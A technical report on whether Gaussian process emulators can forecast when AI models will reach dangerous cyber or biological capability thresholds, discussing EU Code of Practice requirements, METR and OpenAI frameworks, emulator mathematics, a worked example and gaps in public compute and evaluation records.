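# Emulators and Gaussian processes for forecasting when AI models cross dangerous capability thresholds

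## Capability thresholds and the demand for dates

Emulators are fast statistical models that approximate experiments too demanding to run many times. An engineer who can run a simulation only a few times fits an emulator to those runs and uses it to predict the results of the missing ones. The emulator is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves, which gives an uncertainty with each prediction.

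Developers of advanced AI models have a similar problem. They test their models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The tests are slow and costly, so results are scarce, but companies and regulators want to know when a future model will be capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Whether an emulator could predict that date depends partly on statistics but more on how AI models improve.

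### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation is a scored test of what a model can do under fixed conditions. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. European rules use the term "systemic risk tiers" for these levels.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a cyber example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. The example concerns the danger of a model that can carry out damaging attacks on its own, for no more than human experts would charge. To make this testable, METR sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on offensive cyber challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. An evaluator therefore needs a set of challenges with known human times, an agent with suitable tools,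 and enough attempts to tell a 50% success rate from a 30% one. CVE-Bench, one of the test suites METR suggests, scores agents on exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications.

Biology is harder, because nobody can score a model on whether it helps a novice make a weapon. METR's biological threshold is expert-level, interactive guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of developing, acquiring or using a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people. The available tests are proxies, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions in text and images. Instead of a passing score, METR's draft uses three models from 2025 as reference points (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think). Their developers had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached the companies' own biological thresholds. Any model that performs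 about as well on the proxy tests counts as having crossed METR's threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people, indicates otherwise.

OpenAI reasons in a similar way. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs proxy tests with score levels fixed in advance, then adds expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour) and outside evaluations before it reaches a judgement. Some of the tests can rule out a crossing but cannot establish one. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out a crossing, it has treated the model as having crossed. A company may therefore declare a crossing well before any model has the ability, and a forecaster who fits a curve to such declarations is partly measuring corporate caution.

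### Why there are so few results

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the fullest public account of what a serious evaluation requires. Evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days to design, debug, run and analyse a test. They need expertise in the field (indicatively, a relevant doctorate or three years' work), access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing budget for long runs and re-runs. Engineers must check the results for bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. In most cases the developer must also use independent outside evaluators.

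Developers rarely go through the full process. The Code requires it before a model goes on the market and after certain material changes, with lighter and possibly automated tests in between. METR's draft suggests running the lighter tests at various points, including each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For example, using the same amount of compute with a training recipe twice as efficient doubles effective compute. Under that rule, a developer who scaled up effective compute tenfold would get three results, and one who scaled it up a hundredfold would get six.

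A result can also systematically understate a model's capability, because evaluators see only the performance they manage to elicit. Elicitation effort is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning, attempts and running time they use to do this, and more of it can raise the score of an unchanged model. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use and misuse.

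### Why the date matters before the crossing

Many safeguards take too long to install for a developer to wait until tests show that a model needs them. METR's draft requires a company to have security that would keep most malicious attackers from stealing a model before it develops one that reaches the cyber or biological threshold, so someone has to predict the crossing before training ends. Other measures must be in place before release: identity checks on users who want the advanced capabilities, monitoring for criminal use, and training the model to refuse. For biology, METR also requires that thousands of hours of red-teaming find no universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the safeguards in all cases.

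METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including commitments to halt deployment, and even development, if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's policy, a model with too much remaining risk is not released until further measures reduce that risk. If a company expects a capability later than it actually arrives, it can therefore be left with a finished model it cannot use, or be tempted to use it anyway. Expecting the capability too early does less harm, but it costs money and causes delay, and after several false alarms a company may start to ignore the forecasts.

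### The European duty to estimate

The clearest demand for dates comes from the same Code, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers is on the list. The safety chapter binds only signatories whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", and its drafters expected between 5 and 15 companies to fall into that group.

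Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be given as "time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates that several companies produce together. The signatory must give reasons for the estimate, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

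This request is fairly demanding when read with Measure 4.1. Signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For most risks they may use another criterion if tiers do not fit, but not for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must therefore provide at least four timelines and keep them up to date. Once a model passes one tier, the estimate concerns the next, for which the company by definition has no result from its own models.

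Under Measure 4.2, the estimates can require a signatory to act. It must do so if a model's risk is unacceptable, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. Possible steps include withholding, restricting or recalling the model.

The Code leaves the method open. METR's template for the cyber estimate has blank spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. OpenAI's public framework, which serves as the published summary of its European one, gives tiers but no dates. The unredacted copy that signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, may contain dates. Outsiders cannot check unpublished estimates against events, and the AI Office may not be able to either. In a statement accompanying the final text, the drafting chairs worried that the Office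 lacked the capacity to follow trends at the frontier and urged it to set up a foresight unit.

The signatories and the AI Office, which chairs their taskforce, have since begun to work through individual measures. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways to support risk assessment with data on how people use a released model. Under Measure 3.5, signatories are to use their best efforts to gather information for the timeline estimates through such monitoring. The monitoring would give them evidence from outside the test suite, but only about models already on the market.

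### What an emulator is

Emulation is attractive here because an emulator produces a distribution, which could fill in the blank percentiles. The idea comes from computer simulation. *Massively parallel approximate Gaussian process regression* (2013) gives aircraft design, climate science and epidemiology as fields where researchers simulate what would be too expensive or unethical to try, but where the simulations take so much computation that they can run only a limited number. An emulator fitted to those runs gives a distribution over the output for any new input, using far less computation than another run.

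A 2022 study in *Dynamics of Hot QCD Matter*, a collection of work on the matter that forms when heavy nuclei collide, shows how to build and test an emulator. The physicists ran a model with six adjustable parameters at 300 combinations of values, spread out to cover the space, and fitted a Gaussian process to the outputs. They then ran the model at fifty new combinations drawn at random. The emulator's predictions matched the results well, but the error grew with distance from the nearest of the original 300 combinations.

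Because of that last finding, this report distinguishes interpolation, which is prediction within the range of inputs already tested, from extrapolation, which is prediction outside it. *Initial conditions of bulk matter in ultrarelativistic nuclear collisions* (2019) describes emulators as "essentially fancy interpolators". A forecast of a threshold that no model has reached will nearly always be an extrapolation, because the model that reaches it will probably have more compute, better data or a better training method than any model in the sample.

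Forecasters can also use scaling laws and time horizons to estimate when models will cross a threshold. A scaling law is a fixed formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's error or score to its compute, data or size. The forecaster chooses the shape of the curve in advance and uses the results only to set its constants. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's cyber threshold is a time horizon of eight hours, and a forecaster can estimate when the trend in measured horizons will reach that length.

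### The argument in five premises

The case for using an emulator to forecast a crossing date runs as follows.

1. Capability depends on a few inputs that someone can measure. The natural candidates are compute, data and elicitation effort. If an unrecorded change in training method moves the score as much as a doubling of compute does, the emulator is missing an input it needs.
2. Capability changes smoothly between the points tested and beyond them. Physicists who interpolate need only the first half of this. A forecaster needs both.
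3. Forecasters can predict the future path of the inputs. An emulator by itself gives a score for a given amount of compute, data and effort, and says nothing about the month in which a developer will have them. A company forecasting its own models, as the Code requires, at least knows its own plans.
4. A threshold on a test score stands for the danger. METR's draft warns that there is no "clear mapping" from benchmark scores to the capacity for harm in the world.
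5. The stated error covers the real sources of error. The width that comes out of a fit reflects the scatter in the results and the assumptions of the fit. It does not include the chance that those assumptions are wrong, or that every score in the sample is too low because the evaluators elicited too little.

If all five premises are true, an emulator fitted to past evaluations yields a range of crossing dates that a company or regulator can reasonably plan around. A forecaster who is wrong about future spending on compute will find out within a year or so. Systematic under-elicitation is worse because it makes every estimated date too late, and running more tests with the same weak methods makes the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. A forecaster with a more modest aim, such as predicting how an already tested model would score with twice as many attempts, does not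 need the third premise and needs only a much weaker form of the second.

The most direct test of the method would be to build a Gaussian process emulator of dangerous capability results across compute, data and elicitation effort, but nobody appears to have published one. A company may have one in private, or an obscure publication may exist, but the four works on forecasting dangerous capabilities that METR's draft recommends rely on expert judgement or fitted trends. The evidence for and against the method is therefore indirect, and comes from other fields or from tests of one premise at a time. An AI developer also could not easily copy the physicists' check. The physicists could run their model at fifty new points whenever they liked, but testing a forecast of a crossing requires results from the next frontier model, and the crossing may have happened by the time those are in.

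## How a Gaussian process emulator works

Gaussian process emulators grew out of kriging, a method that geostatisticians had by the 1960s for estimating a quantity across a region from measurements at scattered sites. According to Gramacy, in *Historical Perspective*, statisticians borrowed it for computer experiments, where a fitted Gaussian process became the standard surrogate.

### Origins in computer experiments

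*Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) addresses computer codes that take a lot of computation to run and always give the same output for the same inputs. Ordinary regression attributes scatter around a curve to random error, but these codes have none. The paper treats a code's output as a single realisation of a random process, with probabilities that describe the analyst's ignorance of the output at untried inputs. This gives a predictor that needs little computation, an uncertainty for each prediction, and a statistical basis for choosing which inputs to run.

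Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, used real-world measurements to learn a code's unknown inputs. They call this "calibration", which is different from a forecaster's calibration. One of their examples uses data from a release of radiation at Tomsk. Their method carries the remaining uncertainty about the inputs into the predictions. It also tries to correct for the gap between output and observation that remains even with the best-fitting inputs, using a second Gaussian process to represent it. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, concedes that there is usually very little information about this gap. For AI, the corresponding gap is between a test score and harm in the world, and there are even fewer observations of such harm.

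O'Hagan uses a toy function, f(x) = x + 3 sin(x/2), to show how much an emulator can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a function's average output when its input is uncertain. An emulator fitted to three runs estimates the average with a standard deviation of 0.051. Random sampling would need about 500 runs to do as well. The emulator needs fewer runs because it assumes the function is smooth, so if the function's value at 1 is known, its value at 1.1 cannot be very different. Each run therefore gives information about nearby inputs, which random sampling does not use.

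In *Quantifying properties of hot and dense QCD matter through systematic model-to-data comparison*, Bernhard, Marcy and colleagues (2015) used an emulator to find which settings of a nuclear collision model reproduce measurements from the Large Hadron Collider. The model had five inputs, including the viscosity of the hot matter that a collision creates. Each setting required thousands of simulated collisions, and the study used more than five million hours of processor time. A grid with ten values of each input would have required 100,000 settings. The physicists ran 256, spread out to leave no large gaps, and discarded two near the edge of the range that gave non-physical results. They fitted the emulator to the other 254, then used it in place of the model for a search of about ten million steps.

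Problems with fewer inputs need fewer runs. Petersen, Coleman-Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Constraining the initial state granularity with bulk observables in Au+Au collisions*, trained an emulator with two inputs on 30 runs. Heavy-ion physicists usually use 10 to 40 runs per input, which gives uncertainties between a few percent and perhaps 20%, according to Paquet (2023), in *Applications of emulation and Bayesian methods in heavy-ion physics*. Pratt, Savchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Emulating Smooth Functions for Bayesian Analyses*, suspect that smooth models require fewer. With 12 inputs, 13 runs would determine an exactly linear output, and 91 would determine an exactly quadratic one. An AI developer that tests at each doubling during a hundredfold scale-up gets six results, less than half the number needed for the linear case.

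### A distribution over curves

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression*, define a Gaussian process as a set of random variables in which every finite subset follows a multivariate normal distribution. Here the random variables are the values of an unknown function f, one for each possible input x. Suppose x is training compute and f(x) is a model's score. Before any test, the analyst's beliefs about the scores at any three amounts of compute form a three-dimensional normal distribution. For a thousand closely spaced amounts, the distribution has a thousand dimensions, and a random draw from it, plotted against x, looks like a curve.

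A mean function and a kernel fully specify a Gaussian process. The mean function m(x) is the trend the analyst assumes, giving the expected value of f at x before any data are observed. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), which determines how much an unexpected value at one input should change the prediction at another.

The most common kernel is the squared-exponential:

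k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal standard deviation σ is the typical distance between the function and its assumed trend. The length-scale ℓ is the distance between inputs over which correlation fades. Two points one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three, so a result has almost no effect on predictions that far away.

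Pratt and colleagues derive this formula by writing the unknown function as a polynomial with random, independent coefficients and requiring that the analyst's beliefs stay the same when the input space is shifted or rotated. Only the squared-exponential kernel satisfies both conditions, and its length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the higher-order terms lose importance. An analyst who chooses this kernel therefore assumes that the function is close to a low-order polynomial over distances short compared with ℓ.

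Curves drawn from a squared-exponential process are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. The Matérn kernels allow rougher ones. With d for the distance between the two inputs, the two most popular versions are:

Matérn 3/2: k = σ² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

Matérn 5/2: k = σ² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

The Matérn 3/2 kernel gives curves that can be differentiated once, and the 5/2 kernel gives curves that can be differentiated twice. For inputs one length-scale apart, the correlations are 0.48 and 0.52 respectively. Both kernels still assume a continuous function. An emulator with any of these kernels will smooth over a jump in the true function, so analysts who expect a jump use other constructions.

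When an emulator has several inputs, each gets its own length-scale. A very long length-scale means that the input hardly matters, so fitting the emulator can reveal which inputs to ignore. O'Hagan points out that 200 runs are very sparse in 25 dimensions, but if only five of the inputs have much effect, the runs are dense enough in those five.

Test scores also contain random error, so the usual model of a result is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation τ. This adds τ² to the variance of each result but doesn't change the covariance between different results. The fitted curve may then miss the points slightly, whereas without the noise term it must pass exactly through every one.

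### From results to predictions

Once results come in, the analyst keeps only the curves that agree with them, allowing for noise. For normal distributions there is an exact formula for what remains. The prediction at a new input x₀ is again a normal distribution, with mean and variance

μ(x₀) = m(x₀) + k₀ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x₀) = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k₀

The symbols are as follows:

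- y is the list of n observed results, and m is the list of values that the mean function assigns to the same inputs, so y − m is how far each result departed from the trend.
- K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of tested inputs.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so τ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.
- k₀ is the list of kernel values between x₀ and each tested input, and the raised T turns it from a column into a row.
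- k(x₀, x₀) is the variance at x₀ before any data, which equals σ² for the kernels above.

The predicted mean is therefore the trend plus a weighted sum of the observed results' departures from it. The weights are large for tested inputs close to x₀. The matrix inverse also reduces the weight on results that largely repeat one another.

Garnett (2023), in the chapter *Gaussian Processes*, works through the case of a single observation. If the observation has correlation ρ with the value to be predicted and is z standard deviations above expectation, the prediction moves up by ρz standard deviations and the uncertainty shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ²). The uncertainty falls slowly as the correlation rises, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.87. Under a squared-exponential kernel, even a noise-free observation is that strongly correlated only with values within about half a length-scale.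 At two length-scales, it removes less than 1% of the uncertainty.

The variance formula contains neither the test results, y, nor the assumed trend, m. The stated uncertainty depends on where the tests were and on the kernel and noise settings, so it is the same whether the results fit the trend or contradict it. Surprising results can widen it only if they lead the analyst to change the settings.

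### Three evaluations and a forecast

Suppose a developer has tested three models on a set of cyber tasks, and the models were trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The input x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so its values are 24, 25 and 26. The success rate p must stay between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution extends beyond that range, so the output is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The three results are −3, −2 and −0.5, which correspond to success rates of about 5%, 12% and 38%.

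This example uses a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1 (a tenfold increase in compute) and a signal standard deviation of 1.5. The noise standard deviation is 0.3. The mean function is a constant, −2, near the average of the three results. This choice is common, and Bernhard and colleagues note that analysts often set the mean function to zero because they can subtract the average from the data first.

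The kernel gives each score a variance of 2.25, with a covariance of 1.36 between neighbouring scores and 0.30 between the outer two. The scores differ from the mean by −1, 0 and 1.5.

For a model at x = 25.5, between the second and third tests, the formula assigns weights of −0.12, 0.63 and 0.50 to those departures. The weighted sum is 0.87, so the prediction is −2 + 0.87 = −1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.32. This corresponds to a success rate of 24%, which looks plausible given the rates of 12% and 38% in the second and third tests. The standard deviation of 0.32 applies to the model's underlying log-odds. For the result of a new test, it would be 0.44, because the test adds noise.

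At x = 28, a hundred times the compute of the largest model tested, the nearest result is two length-scales away, so the weights shrink to 0.06, −0.14 and 0.21. The weighted sum is only 0.25. The prediction is −1.75, which corresponds to a success rate of 15%, and its standard deviation is 1.48.

In the data, success rises from 5% to 38% over two steps, but the emulator predicts that it will fall to 15% two steps later. The arithmetic is correct. Far from the data, the correlations approach zero and the prediction returns to the mean function, which the analyst set at −2. The predicted curve therefore peaks at about x = 26.3 and then declines. The standard deviation also returns to 1.48, almost the 1.5 that the analyst assumed before any tests.

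One fix is to give the emulator a trend. The least-squares line through the three points rises by 1.25 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. If the analyst replaces the constant with this line and treats the line as known, the prediction at 28 becomes 1.96 in log-odds, or 88%, and the standard deviation is still 1.48.

| Log₁₀ compute | Predicted log-odds, constant mean | Predicted log-odds, straight-line mean | Standard deviation, either mean |
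|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | −1.13 (24%) | −1.28 (22%) | 0.32 |
| 27 | −0.93 (28%) | 0.82 (69%) | 1.12 |
| 28 | −1.75 (15%) | 1.96 (88%) | 1.48 |
| 30 | −2.00 (12%) | 4.42 (99%) | 1.50 |

The two emulators nearly agree between the tested points because the data determine the prediction there, but they diverge beyond those points, where the mean function determines it. At 28, the 95% interval runs from 1% to 76% with the constant mean and from 28% to 99% with the linear mean. Each emulator's central prediction lies outside the other's interval, although both were fitted to the same three results and give the same standard deviation.

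The choice of kernel matters much less here. Replacing the squared-exponential kernel with a Matérn 3/2 kernel that has the same settings changes the constant-mean prediction at 28 from −1.75 to −1.78.

Treating the line as known also understates the uncertainty, since its slope comes from three noisy points. An analyst can estimate the line and the Gaussian process together, without prior assumptions about the line's height or slope. The prediction at 28 is then 2.05, close to the earlier one, but the standard deviation rises from 1.48 to 3.39. The 95% interval on the success rate runs from 1% to more than 99.9%. On these assumptions, three evaluations provide almost no information about a model with a hundred times more compute, and most of the earlier forecast's apparent precision came from treating the slope as known.

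O'Hagan recommends first fitting a simple trend by regression, then using the Gaussian process to model what the trend misses. He prefers a straight line because he has found that a quadratic rarely fits real curvature well enough to justify the extra terms. Petersen and colleagues also removed linear effects before fitting. Within the tested range, a good trend slightly reduces the number of runs needed, and a poor one does little harm because the data correct it. A forecaster of AI capabilities has no data beyond the frontier to correct a poor trend, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of trend, or mean function. That choice is much like choosing the formula for a scaling law.

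### Fitting the settings

The example took σ, ℓ and τ as given. In practice analysts estimate them from the results, usually by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the results actually observed. Its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π

where C stands for K + τ²I and |C| is its determinant. The first term penalises settings that fit the data badly. The second penalises flexible settings, which spread their probability over so many possible curves that little is left for the one observed. The third is a constant.

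Bernhard and colleagues illustrate the balance with made-up data. With a short length-scale and little noise, the curve wiggles through every point, and the complexity penalty makes the likelihood low. With a long length-scale and a lot of noise, the curve is nearly straight and misses the pattern, so the likelihood is also low. The likelihood is highest between these extremes. In the real study, they repeated the search at least 100 times from random starting points because the likelihood can have several peaks. They then fixed the settings at the best values found, which ignores uncertainty about the settings. They judged this acceptable because their sample was large and the predictions barely changed with the settings.

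Three evaluations are too few for that defence. If the length-scale in the example were 3 instead of 1, with the constant mean and everything else unchanged, the prediction at 25.5 would fall only from 24% to 21%, but the prediction at 28 would rise from 15% to 57%. It would still return to the mean eventually, falling to 41% at 30. The three results favour the shorter length-scale by a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, which is weak evidence. The evidence about the mean function is no stronger. The likelihood ratio favours the straight line over the constant by 2.2, and the line had an advantage because it was fitted to the same results.

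### Checking on held-out runs

Analysts test an emulator on new runs because a sufficiently flexible one can always fit its training runs well. In the 2022 collision study, Bernhard and colleagues used 64 new runs, and the emulator's predictions agreed with the results to within the stated uncertainty. Most of the remaining scatter came from noise in the simulations themselves.

If the emulator is sound, about 95% of the new results should also fall within two standard deviations of their predictions. O'Hagan explains that too many large misses suggest that the assumed function is too smooth and the uncertainty too small, and that the assumed function is too rough if the results lie much closer to the predictions than the standard deviations imply.

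When new runs are too expensive, the analyst can leave out some existing runs, refit the emulator to the rest, predict the omitted runs, and repeat with a different group. Paquet thinks this probably works better than a single split into training and validation runs. The method also suits AI evaluations, where results are scarce.

In the three-point example, the natural test of a forecast is to hide the most recent result, at 26, and predict it from the first two. The constant-mean emulator predicts −1.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, including noise. The actual result was −0.5, one standard deviation away. For the other emulator, the line through the first two points gives −1 with the same standard deviation, so the result is 0.4 standard deviations away. Both emulators pass, yet they predict 15% and 88% at 28. A developer would need many more results, or a larger gap between the training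 and test points, to distinguish between them this way.

### How evaluations differ from simulator runs

Noise is the easiest difference to handle, since the collision models are noisy too. Physicists reduce the noise by simulating more collisions at each setting, and an evaluator can likewise give a model more attempts. The number needed depends on the model's success rate. To get a noise standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, an evaluator needs roughly 50 independent attempts when the success rate is 38%, about 105 when it is 12%, and nearly 250 when it is 5%. If every model gets the same number of attempts, the weakest models have the noisiest scores, and an emulator with a single τ gives those scores too much weight. A model that fails every task has log-odds of minus infinity, which the formulas cannot use. The analyst then has to model the counts of successes and failures directly,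 which requires approximations instead of the exact solution.

The noise term also represents errors that average to zero, but weak elicitation only lowers scores. Garnett notes that an analyst can subtract the average error if it is known. Nobody knows the average shortfall from weak elicitation, though, and it may differ between models.

A simulator's configuration file lists all its inputs, but outsiders often cannot find out everything that went into an AI model. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations may differ in their data, their architecture and everything done to them after the main training run. An emulator whose only input is compute must treat the resulting difference in scores as noise. The noise term assumes that such differences are independent from model to model, but successive models from one developer share much of their recipe, so their scores may all lie above or below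 the general trend. The emulator then treats ten such results as more informative than they are. If better recipes have tended to arrive along with more compute, the emulator also attributes the whole improvement to compute, and its forecasts go wrong when compute and recipes stop improving together.

The hardest difference to work around is that nobody can simply choose a point at the frontier and run it. Bernhard and colleagues set wide ranges for their inputs so that the settings they were looking for would probably lie inside. Their function was also very smooth over those ranges. For the combination of outputs that accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, the shortest fitted length-scale in one version of the model was 1.2 times the full range of its input. Every prediction they needed was therefore an interpolation within about one length-scale of many runs. Petersen and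 colleagues also plotted their emulator beyond the runs, in settings where the collision code becomes numerically unstable. The variance grew there as expected, but they did not need those predictions.

In the three-point example, the model at 28 lies two length-scales beyond the last result, and a developer would have to train it to get a result there. Evaluators can get other results more easily by testing existing models with more attempts, better tools or longer running times, or by training small models to fill gaps lower on the compute scale. Predictions for these cases are interpolations, or short extrapolations that evaluators can check within days.

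## Compute, data and elicitation effort as inputs

The first premise is that capability depends on a few inputs that someone can measure. An emulator built on it would treat a test score y as

y = f(c, d, e) + ε

where c is training compute, d is data, e is elicitation effort and ε is noise. Each input needs a number that means the same thing for every model in the sample, but each of the three covers several different quantities, and developers publish only some of them.

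### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the common estimate C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Outsiders can calculate C this way only if developers publish both figures.

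The estimate covers pre-training, in which developers train a model on huge amounts of varied data to give it broad knowledge. They then refine the model in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones.

The same amount of compute improves a model by different amounts in pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training compute more effectively, which by Epoch AI's rough estimate let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold with no loss of performance. GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final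 training run than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search. An emulator with total compute as its only input would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

An emulator can take pre-training and reinforcement learning compute as separate inputs, but the effect of each depends on the amount of the other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning in one small model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In larger models, more reinforcement learning sometimes did not change the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, or slightly lowered it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare training compute with inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Matching the gain from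 100 times more inference compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning, so a curve fitted to those years would show returns that are unlikely to last.

A model's total training compute depends partly on how it is defined. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether the compute used to train a large model should count toward the total for a small model trained on data the large one wrote.

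Outside estimates of a developer's compute add further error. In estimating training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. Its 90% interval for compute spending on MiniMax's Hailuo 02 runs from $5 million to $51 million. An equally uncertain estimate of operations would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. The straight line fitted to the three example evaluations rose by 1.25 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, so an error of one standard deviation would shift the expected score by about 0.4 in log-odds, compared with test noise of 0.3. The standard Gaussian process formulas leave out this error because they treat the inputs as exact.

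### Data

Data is measured in tokens, but C ≈ 6ND ties the number of tokens, D, to compute, C, so doubling the tokens for a model of fixed size, N, doubles the compute. An analyst can separate the effects of data and compute only by comparing models that split the same compute differently between size and data, and developers have been changing that split over time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models have shrunk by a factor of about 0.58 a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. Developers accept this inefficiency because small models cost less to run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, correct for it by converting each model's compute to the least that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction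 error. The correction requires both N and D, and it covers only pre-training.

Data quality has no agreed unit. The models that Ruan and colleagues studied include families trained on ordinary text, computer code and synthetic data generated by other models, and ability increases with compute at a different rate in each family. Content matters even more for dangerous capabilities. Removing virology papers from the training data barely changes the token count but may greatly change the model's score on a virology test.

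An emulator can still include quality as a label, with a separate offset or slope for each training recipe. This works for interpolation within a recipe that already has several results. But the model that crosses a threshold may well use a new recipe, with no earlier results from which to estimate the offset or slope.

### What outsiders can see

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public records. Costa found that the records could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so the paper audits the records instead. It covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 systems, of which 27 are closed (their developers keep the parameters private) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the parameters). Costa chose these systems partly because they had the records the analysis needed, so a full list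 of releases would probably show even larger gaps.

Costa's counts imply the following overlap between compute estimates and METR time horizons:

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 7 | 19 |
| No METR time horizon | 36 | 0 |

Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. The seven systems with both come from a narrow period, and Costa shows that a line through them looks smooth. That line cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, data or elicitation. By the heavy-ion physicists' rule of thumb, seven systems are too few for one input, let alone three. Fitting an emulator only to complete records also treats the remaining systems as typical, although disclosure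 depends on the company and the year.

Changes in the tests further distort measured progress. Seven systems have results on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, two versions of METR's measurement. Costa regressed the new results on the old, using logarithmic scales, and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same constant, but at 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on the new one. The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system is left out.

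If an analyst pools old-version results for early models with new-version results for later ones, the fitted surface may jump at the changeover. It will also be about 20% steeper afterwards even if models improve at the same rate, so the estimated doubling time will be 17% too short on the old scale. Converting the old results first is better, but it adds uncertainty from the conversion. For a model three doublings from the middle of the seven, the ends of Costa's interval for the slope give horizons that differ by a factor of about two.

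The result can also depend on the scale an analyst picks. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, close enough to 1 that a constant shift described the change well, but it was 1.312 in percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the score. Neither comparison had enough systems to be conclusive. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%, and detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 shared systems.

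Most of the evidence also comes from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, excluding release records. That number matches two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI models relative to the time they take people, all 52 results share the error, but an emulator with independent noise treats that error as if it averages out. An analyst can add a shared offset for each source to the kernel, but estimating that offset requires other programmes to test the same systems, and few do.

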